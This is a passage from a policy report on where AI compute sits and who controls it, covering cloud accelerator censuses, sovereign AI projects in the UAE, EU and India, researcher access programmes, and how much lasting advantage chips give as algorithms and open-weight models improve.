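China had no H100s because of export controls, but Chile also had none, which the controls don't explain. Researchers interviewed ten experts, some from cloud companies, who suggested that cloud companies put their best chips in a few large American sites because developers can send training work there from far away. A voice assistant has to answer quickly, so it needs a machine near its users, but an older one is often good enough.

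The census could not measure how many chips each region had because cloud companies would not disclose the numbers. A region with a hundred A100s therefore counted as much as one with 50,000. The United States had 22 per cent of the regions with GPUs, but *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026), which measures data centres by electrical power, puts its share of AI capacity in 2024 at 67 per cent. The census also left out Google's TPUs, private clusters such as Meta's, and public supercomputers such as Finland's LUMI, which has 11,912 AMD GPUs.

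The same researchers later repeated the count with three European providers added. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found 132 regions with AI accelerators, in 33 countries. Brazil was the only South American country with any, and South Africa was the only African one. In 2023, Argentina, Chile and Peru had also offered V100s. Those three countries may have since lost their accelerators, or the team may have changed which chips it counted.

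The OECD has since automated this work. Its software queries each cloud company's systems for the chips available in every zone, a smaller unit than a region, and sorts them into four tiers by capability. It still cannot count the chips, and its top tier includes both the A100 and the B200, although the B200 has about seven times the processing performance by the measure that American export rules use.

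The number of data centres in an African country is a poor guide to its AI compute. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) lists 64 data centres in South Africa, 28 in Nigeria and 19 in Kenya, but the Oxford team found no public cloud accelerators in Nigeria or Kenya. Researchers there have mostly had to use clouds in Europe or the United States.

### Territory, operators and chips

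Foreign governments may still have authority over a data centre inside a country's borders. The follow-up paper *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) therefore separately examines how much compute is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the accelerators.

Brazil has compute on its territory but controls neither the operators nor the chips. None of the nine cloud companies in the follow-up is Brazilian, and in 2023 the only Brazilian cloud region with GPUs used Nvidia's. Brazilian courts can order an inspection of a data centre in Brazil, but if its operator is American, the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American investigators demand the data stored there. Under the US rule of November 2026, a Brazilian company that wanted to replace the American operator would need a US licence to get advanced accelerators,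 though the American company does not need one.

Ownership of compute is more concentrated than its location. American companies run 87 of the 132 regions with accelerators, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. If sovereignty means having domestic operators as well as domestic machines, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify. Those European countries still need chips from American designers, which rely on TSMC to make them.

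Richardson, Yi and colleagues (*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, 2025) looked beyond the big cloud providers at 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated only 18 per cent of the projects, but by value they operated 48 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for domestic companies and 5 per cent for Chinese companies. The researchers could not identify an operator for the remaining 36 per cent by value.

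The true American share by value could therefore be from 48 to 84 per cent. It is probably nearer the lower figure, because the researchers started from a list of well-known operators, and a project run by Amazon is easier to recognise than one run by a small local company. The data end in 2024 and leave out many Chinese sites, but they are still good evidence that foreign companies often run the data centres built in a country.

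### Sovereign AI in the Gulf, Europe and India

Governments use the term "sovereign AI" for AI capacity they control, and companies use it for products they sell to those governments. Three large projects with this label differ in who pays and who runs the machines.

| | UAE–US campus | EU gigafactories | IndiaAI Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $30 billion for the first phase | €20 billion planned | 45.6 billion rupees ($550 million) for compute |
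| Planned capacity | 5 gigawatts | Up to five sites with about 100,000 chips each | 10,000 GPUs at first |
| Delivered | Buildings for 200 megawatts | None known to be running | About 38,000 GPUs on offer by late 2025 |
| Suppliers | Nvidia, with OpenAI and Oracle as operators | Not settled at the start of 2026 | Indian cloud companies, mostly with Nvidia chips |
| Main conditions | US approval of chip buyers, matching investment in America | Private investors pay most of the cost | Users apply and pay a reduced price |

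The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the Emirati campus in May 2025 in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), with the state-backed company G42 leading construction. Reuters reported at the time that the UAE might import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with only a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. The UAE also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as its own. In July 2026 the US government let the UAE government and approved companies, including G42, buy AI chips without individual licences. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, quotes the official notice, in which the US government praised the UAE's "key role" in advancing American interests during the war with Iran.

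The same war showed that hosting compute at home can expose it to attack. Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and a month later Iran's armed forces named the new campus as a target in a published video. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, relays a Reuters report that officials now want several smaller sites, some of them underground and with air defences. Reuters could not establish whether the government had approved the plan or what it would cost. The first phase will probably go ahead with extra protection, according to 凤凰网. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the first two buildings are finished and testing is about to begin.

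The European Commission announced its gigafactories in February 2025, and by June it had received 76 expressions of interest in building them. Under the funding rules that governments agreed in January 2026, the EU can pay up to 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment. Member states must contribute at least as much, and private investors pay the rest. European researchers and companies get computing time in return for the public money.

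The budget is tight. At $40,000 for each chip and its share of a server, 100,000 chips would cost $4 billion. That is most of the €4 billion each site would get from an equal split of the €20 billion, before the cost of buildings and power lines. If all five sites used B200s, their combined capacity would equal about 1.1 million H100s, less than OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. No European company makes a comparable accelerator, so most of the chips will almost certainly be American.

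India's scheme subsidises GPU rentals instead of buying chips. Cloud companies offer GPUs at an agreed price, and the government pays up to 40 per cent of the bill for start-ups, researchers and public bodies. Late in 2025 the government said users paid an average of 65 rupees an hour, about 75 cents. A few months later, a one-year H100 rental cost $2.35 an hour on the open market, though India's average also includes cheaper chips. If the subsidy is 40 per cent of the full price, keeping all 38,000 GPUs in use would cost the government about 14 billion rupees a year, and the budget would last a little over three years.

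The 38,000 GPUs are those that companies have offered, and fewer may be in use. But the scheme has supported at least one large project. In 2025 the government awarded the start-up Sarvam the use of 4,096 H100s for six months to build a model for Indian languages. Running continuously at 40 per cent of their top speed, these chips could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in that time, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4. Indian companies operate the machines, so India has more control over the operators than the UAE will have over those at its campus, but India depends just as much on foreign chips.

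### The comparison with oil concessions

In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (January 2026), Yew, Creasey and colleagues compare countries buying sovereign AI today to Middle Eastern governments that gave British and American companies exclusive rights to look for oil and sell it in the early twentieth century. They argue that today's buyers risk similar dependence. Their argument concerns who defines sovereignty. Nvidia describes sovereign AI as a nation's capacity to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks, a definition a country can meet while buying every chip from Nvidia.

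Much of the paper compares how the companies presented themselves. The oil company Aramco, then American-owned, called its business in Saudi Arabia a partnership and hired historians to write about its part in building the nation. Nvidia also speaks of partnership and national leadership, and has urged Japan to generate more electricity for AI.

The parallels in training and contracts matter more. British oil companies trained local workers to be more productive, but seldom to run the business. Yew and colleagues see the same risk when Nvidia teaches 100,000 Indian developers to use its tools. Some of those tools are free to try, but commercial use requires a licence with a list price of $4,500 per GPU a year, or $45 million for a cluster of 10,000. In Iran, disputes about who should control the oil became negotiations over the royalty formula. Later contracts gave producing countries formal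 ownership, but many of these countries could not inspect the companies' operations well enough to exercise it.

Cloud companies can also withdraw their services. The paper cites Microsoft's decision in 2025 to end an Israeli military unit's access to a cloud service. Many people welcomed the decision, but it was up to Microsoft whether to end that access.

Yew and colleagues admit that the analogy is imperfect. Oil companies came to buy something the host country already had, whereas AI companies offer to supply something it lacks. Companies can also build data centres almost anywhere, while oil is found only in certain places. But they argue that the host still provides land, electricity and data, and that describing the projects as gifts can hide what the supplier takes. They do not judge whether countries should join such projects.

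The evidence is also limited because it consists mainly of corporate blog posts and marketing. It shows that Nvidia's language resembles Aramco's, but not that Nvidia's contracts, which are mostly secret, bind governments as oil concessions did. Governments that buy compute may be in a worse position than the analogy implies. A government that nationalised an oil field still had the oil, but one that seized a data centre would have chips that age within a few years and would need the same suppliers to replace them.

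As a remedy, Yew and colleagues suggest measuring how much technical knowledge a project transfers, as Aramco now scores its suppliers on local training, research and salaries. A government could ask, for example, whether its engineers can modify a model without the vendor's software. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* reviewed products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI and found that they increase domestic control over infrastructure and data, but often change the form of dependence on the supplier instead of ending it.

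### Whether a national build-out buys independence

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks many governments have not decided what their compute is for. His 2025 essay *Datacenter Delusions* describes four possible goals. A country might want enough compute to run its most sensitive or urgent applications, such as those that manage a power grid. It might want to run all the AI its people use. It might want to train specialised models, for instance on military data. Or it might want to compete with the leading developers, which also takes talent that few countries have.

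Each goal needs different chips and buildings. Sensitive applications need a small but very secure site, while serving a whole population takes far more machines, many of which can be older. Most of the plans Leicht examined were for the equivalent of 100,000 to 500,000 H100s, with little special security and no estimate of demand. Leicht calls this "No Man's Land", because the country pays for a lot of compute without reaching any of the four goals. A country that could run all its own AI would still import new chips and models, so it would gain only a little independence.

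Leicht allows that a few states might instead become exporters, as oil producers did. The UAE was the best candidate, with a forecast of perhaps two million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 if everything went to plan, but evidently it has not. The first buildings' 200 megawatts could run about 143,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. Even if newer chips did three times as much work for the same power, these buildings would provide less than a quarter of the forecast. The UAE's other data centres are unlikely to make up the difference.

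Part of Leicht's case is also out of date. Leicht warned that small national data centres would struggle to rent out spare capacity because GPU prices had been low and volatile. Since then, rental prices have risen and on-demand capacity has sold out, so a badly planned data centre could probably find tenants for now, which makes it a better investment but doesn't make the country more independent.

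Governments give several reasons for building domestic data centres anyway. Richardson and colleagues note that India's data-centre policy appeals to national interests and that the European Commission treats domestic data centres as essential to sovereignty. Officials also want to keep sensitive data at home, attract investment and avoid being cut off from compute. In South Korea, some of the demand for a national model came after GPT-4 described the ownership of the Dokdo islands as disputed. That is a reason to train or adapt a Korean model, but not necessarily to own a data centre, since developers could rent one for a few months.

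The risk of being cut off is a better argument for local machines than Leicht allows. Suppose a government owns 10,000 chips and replaces a fifth of them each year. If its supplier stopped selling, it would still have 8,000 after one year and 6,000 after two. Two years is long enough to negotiate or find another source. If it had rented the same capacity abroad, it could lose all of it in a day. But owning the chips helps only if the government can run them without the foreign company, so control over the operator may matter more in a crisis than the data centre's location.

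Several think tanks recommend something short of independence. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which governments map their dependencies, spread purchases among suppliers and insist on portable systems. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI and the European Union's Digital-Sovereignty Trap* (2026) opposes excluding cloud providers by nationality and favours faster building permits and grid connections instead.

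The Bennett School's *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025) looks at the demand side of the market. Britain has committed £2 billion, but its public services tend to buy from established foreign companies, which leaves British ones without a reliable first customer. This criticism seems right, and it also applies to India and the EU, because subsidised machines cannot keep a local AI company in business once the subsidy ends.

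### How researchers get compute

Academic researchers use their university's hardware, apply for time on public supercomputers, or accept credits from cloud companies. Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University surveyed 50 academic AI researchers in 2024. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing power at three out of five or lower, and only about a tenth had access to H100 GPUs. Useful work is still possible with limited hardware. The team reproduced a language model with a billion parameters on four A100 GPUs in 18 days, using less than half the GPU time its original developers needed. But training a model the size of GPT-4 on four A100s would take centuries.

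The main American programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) began as a pilot in January 2024. A federal task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. Congress did not provide that money, so the pilot combined time on existing federal supercomputers with donations, including $30 million of computing and software from Nvidia and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. By August 2025 it had supported more than 400 research teams. The NSF then invited bids to run a permanent operations centre for up to $35 million over five years, which would pay for staff and services but not a large new cluster.

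Applicants to the pilot must work at an American institution, such as a university or non-profit. Small companies can qualify if they have a federal grant. Applicants write a short proposal explaining what they need and why, and reviewers match successful projects with a machine or cloud, usually for up to a year. The programme is free for researchers. But donors decide what to offer, so a researcher who needs a large block of connected GPUs may get credits that do not cover it. Relying on donors also makes public research partly dependent on companies that researchers may want to study.

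Some states are funding computing centres for researchers without waiting for Congress. New York's Empire AI, which several universities share, has more than $400 million in public and private funding, over ten times what the NSF offered for the national operations centre.

European governments own more of the machines their researchers use. Britain spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips. The EU lets start-ups and small companies apply for free time on its public supercomputers, with up to 50,000 GPU-hours available through a fast procedure and more after a longer review. At $2.35 an hour, 50,000 GPU-hours would cost $117,500. In that time, H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed could do about a quarter of the calculations used to train GPT-3 in 2020, or less than 1 per cent of a training run of 10^25 operations. A small team can use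 such a grant to adapt or test an existing model, but not to build a leading one.

All these programmes favour domestic applicants. A researcher at a Nigerian university normally cannot apply to NAIRR, and would need a partner in Europe to use most of the public machines there. Renting eight H100s for a month costs about $13,700 at the one-year contract price, and on-demand rentals usually cost more. A $500 million project led by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa aims to build five data centres in Africa, but it will meet only a fraction of the demand, according to TechRepublic's *Global Divide*.

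## How much lasting power control of compute gives

The cost of any given level of AI performance has been falling very fast, so a researcher in Lagos who cannot afford a computing job this year may be able to afford it next year. Sceptics conclude that owning chips gives only a brief advantage. If better algorithms let a rival match a model with a fraction of the hardware, and other developers give their models away, billions spent on compute may buy a lead of only a few months. People who regard compute as a strategic resource accept most of this evidence but think chip owners can renew their lead for as long as they keep buying chips.

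### Cheaper answers, better algorithms and free models

In Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of running a model to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. Over three years, that cost fell by 47 per cent a quarter on average, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

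Efficiency explains only part of this fall in cost. The cost falls by 66 per cent a quarter when a level of performance is new, but by only 32 per cent a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up, in which case some of the early fall comes from shrinking profits. Newer chips also contribute. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which tries to separate the effects of competition, hardware and algorithms, puts the total fall at five- to tenfold a year. These figures are for test questions. A real job also requires paying people to check the results, so its total cost falls more slowly.

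For training, the best-known estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who put 179 models on a single scale of capability using their scores on 38 tests. They assume that

C = k · ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is the number of operations used to train it, k is the gain from extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama. Each generation shares a training recipe, so differences in capability within it should come mainly from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, each year.

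That estimate is very uncertain. One Llama generation alone implies a fourfold annual fall, another implies a twentyfold fall, and the full range runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold fall. On the central figures, frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, so algorithms accounted for just over half of the progress and extra compute for most of the rest.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. He reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that outsiders have typically overestimated the number. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, made much the same point on social media, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).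 Kaplan can see data that outsiders cannot, so his account is strong evidence but hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which evaluated how much AI was speeding up the company's research, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

The sceptics' third piece of evidence is the strength of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each major open-weight release with the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis. The lag is the number of days between the two. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a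 better open model, so by 3 December it had reached 93 days.

Other measures give longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that models can complete, and Epoch AI has looked separately at cybersecurity.

| What the measure compares | Source | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Raschka | 93 days on 3 December 2026 |
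| Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch AI | 4 months on average since January 2026 |
| Length of tasks completed | Mozilla | About 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity skills | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

The shorter figures probably understate how far open models lag, though only by a little. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, presumes that Chinese developers focus slightly more on popular benchmarks than American ones do, and names some unusual tests on which open models were very far behind. But he also calls them strong models and thinks it would be naive to attribute their results to training for the test. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true lag longer. Even so, a lead of three to seven months is short compared with the years it takes to build a chip plant or connect a data centre.

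### What a budget 100 times larger buys

An example shows why both sides can accept the 13-fold figure. Suppose checking a tax return costs $1.30 in AI time this year and 10 cents next year. A small country can spend $1 million a year on such checks, and a large one $100 million.

| Country | Budget | Checks this year | Checks next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $1 million | 0.77 million | 10 million |
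| Large | $100 million | 77 million | 1 billion |

If the small country has five million returns to check, it can afford to check only 15 per cent of them this year. Next year it can check them all for half its budget. The large country can still buy 100 times as many checks, but it may have no use for a billion of them. The lasting value of its bigger budget therefore depends on whether the extra work is worth doing. The number of tax returns is limited, but a company with more customers to serve or more experiments to run can keep finding uses for extra capacity.

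The equation from Ho and colleagues gives a similar result for training. If two developers use the same algorithms, b cancels out:

C₁ − C₂ = k · ln(F₁ / F₂)

With 100 times the compute, the richer developer leads by 0.168 × 4.6, or 0.77 units. That is about 17 months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. If both developers adopt a better algorithm, both scores rise and the gap stays the same. To close the gap through algorithms alone, the poorer developer would need algorithms about 2.6 years ahead of the richer developer's, assuming the central rate of improvement.

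The same equation also supports the sceptics, because capability rises with the logarithm of compute. Spending 100 times as much on training gives a lead of well under two years. Developers also may not all use the same algorithms, and one with less money but better algorithms can make up part of the difference.

Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, applies the point about shared gains to competition between companies. A free model from a rival is less of a threat to leading developers than it seems, because they are also making their own models cheaper to run at any given level of performance. Kimi K3.1 Pro's launch pricing is consistent with this. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, which was half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

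### Where the compute goes

Kaplan's figure for Claude also shows that any one training run uses little of a leading developer's compute. On H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed, 10^26 operations take roughly 69 million GPU-hours, which cost $163 million at $2.35 an hour. The chips Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 could do the run in two and a half days if they could all work on it at once.

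Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026 at almost $10 billion, about 60 times the cost of that run, and finds that its compute spending is growing fourfold a year. The rest of the money goes on other models, research and serving customers. Anthropic has begun to publish figures on this division in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, but outsiders do not know the exact split. A rival that can afford to copy one model is therefore still far from matching the company that made it.

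Kaplan, despite crediting algorithms with most of the progress, calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two claims are compatible because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this, borrowed from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

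If two companies have equally productive labour, including work done by AI, and one has 100 times the research compute, that company makes progress about eight times as fast (100^0.45). That is a large advantage, but much smaller than the difference in hardware. METR had attributed 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would also have expanded its research compute to supply its faster researchers, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below half. The exponents are assumptions, but Tadepalli says the conclusion does not depend on their exact values.

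*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) also assumes that slower investment in compute means slower progress in algorithms. This assumption is hard to test against history because compute and capability have grown steadily together.

There is some evidence against a link between control of compute and control of algorithmic progress. Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 algorithmic innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much hardware each had taken to develop. About half could have been developed with no more computing power than eight H100s provide. A small group can evidently still make important discoveries, even under a limit on its chips.

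A small group may find it harder to recognise which discoveries matter. Epoch AI found that some algorithmic improvements do little at small scale, or even make a model worse, but bring large gains in big training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with a hypothetical method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. A university testing the method at the smaller scale might reasonably abandon it. Even if a large company published the method, the university would gain little from using it at that scale.

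Serving customers takes the most capacity when a product succeeds. On 17 July 2026 Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, then one of the best models in the world. Three days later the company stopped accepting new subscriptions because it had run out of compute (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Agents, which work through long tasks on their own, make such shortages worse because each user can keep a model busy for hours.

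Customers have so far used the savings from more efficient AI to buy more of it, so efficiency does not appear to have made chips less valuable. The price of a one-year H100 rental rose by 38 per cent between October 2025 and March 2026, even as the cost of achieving a given test score fell faster than ever recorded for an important technology. In May, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A memory shortage also contributed to the price rise, so it cannot all be attributed to demand.

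### What Chinese developers have shown

China is the closest thing to a test of developing AI without the best chips. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek-V3's final training run took just 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, or about two months on 2,000 GPUs. Epoch AI also lists training compute estimates beside its capability index, so readers can roughly compare Chinese and American models.

| Model | Released | Estimated training operations | Capability index |
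|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (US) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 (US) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (China) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (China) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, apparently with an eleventh of the compute. At Ho and colleagues' sixfold annual rate of improvement, better algorithms would cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 2.3 over that time. Moonshot may have had unusually good methods, or may have learned from the published output of American models. The estimate of GPT-5's compute may also be too high, and Kaplan's remark about Claude makes this more plausible. But the gap is wide enough that Chinese developers are very probably getting more performance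 from each operation than American ones did a few months earlier.

These results are good evidence that a country can produce excellent models with far less compute than the leaders have. They do little to show that export controls have failed or that chips do not matter, because nobody outside these companies knows exactly which chips they used. Selling the H800 to China was legal until October 2023, and by one estimate, smuggled chips and rented foreign ones together make up almost half of China's AI compute. A strong Chinese model could therefore mean that its developer needed few advanced chips, which suggests that controls on chips are futile, or that it got more of them than the rules intended, which suggests that the controls should be stricter.

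The comparison also lacks a control group, because nobody can observe what Moonshot would have built with unrestricted access to Nvidia's B200. Amazon owns more compute than almost any other company, but its open-weight model Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, was 175 days behind the closed frontier on Raschka's measure, much further behind than Moonshot. So how far an open model lags depends on talent and effort as well as hardware, and Amazon may have had other priorities for its chips.

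Chinese developers' difficulties are clearer in how much AI they can supply. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. Moonshot responded to its own shortage by publishing Kimi K3's weights, which let cloud companies elsewhere run the model on their chips. This spreads the model much further than Moonshot could alone, but customers who use another company's data centre need not pay Moonshot for the computing.

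The American rule of November 2026 may be a better test, since it restricts the rental of advanced chips abroad. If Chinese models fall further behind over the next year or two, access to those chips probably mattered. If they keep pace, the sceptics' case will be much stronger, unless smuggling has replaced the lost rentals.

### Stopping others, setting terms and staying ahead

People who argue about compute often don't distinguish between three kinds of power: stopping others from having a capability, setting the terms on which they get it, and staying ahead of them. The evidence is different for each.

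Controlling chips is a weak way to keep a particular capability from others for long. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that run on a single consumer GPU were at most a year behind the frontier. Once someone publishes a model's weights, no government can recall the copies. If one copy is enough to do serious harm, for example by helping a small group plan a cyberattack, chip controls can delay the danger by months but not remove it. They work better against activities that need scale, such as training many large models or running a million agents at once. A few months' delay can also help if defenders use it to fix vulnerable software.

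The evidence is currently strongest for the power to set terms. Memory suppliers obtain deposits and five-year contracts, cloud companies have obtained shares in AI developers, and the US government has demanded investment from the United Arab Emirates. Open-weight models reduce a developer's power to set terms, because a dissatisfied customer can switch to a free model. But that customer still has to run the model somewhere, so some of the power passes to whoever owns the accelerators. Microsoft or CoreWeave, for example, can charge for running Kimi without having paid to train it.

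The power that comes from controlling compute depends on how scarce compute is and what alternatives buyers have. If memory and grid connections become plentiful, a cloud company will find it harder to demand shares or exclusivity. China has already shown the limits of a supplier's leverage by discouraging its companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip, even after Washington agreed to allow its sale.

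The evidence suggests that control of compute gives a lead of months, which its owner must keep spending money to maintain. Even a large amount of compute does not guarantee that lead. If Epoch AI's speculative estimates are roughly right, xAI used more than seven times as many operations on Grok 4 as OpenAI used on GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scored lower on the index. Hardware also ages quickly, so a company that stopped buying chips would lose its advantage within a few years.

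However, a lag of a few months may matter more than it used to. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyse figures that OpenAI published on how well 13 of its models predict text from the company's own code before any further training. Prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. At that pace, the leader makes as much progress on this measure in four months as it used to make in 28. One company's results on its own code may not carry over to other work, and open-weight developers may be speeding up too. But if they stay four months behind while the leader keeps improving at this rate, the gap between their models and the leader's will be much larger than a four-month lag produced before 2026.
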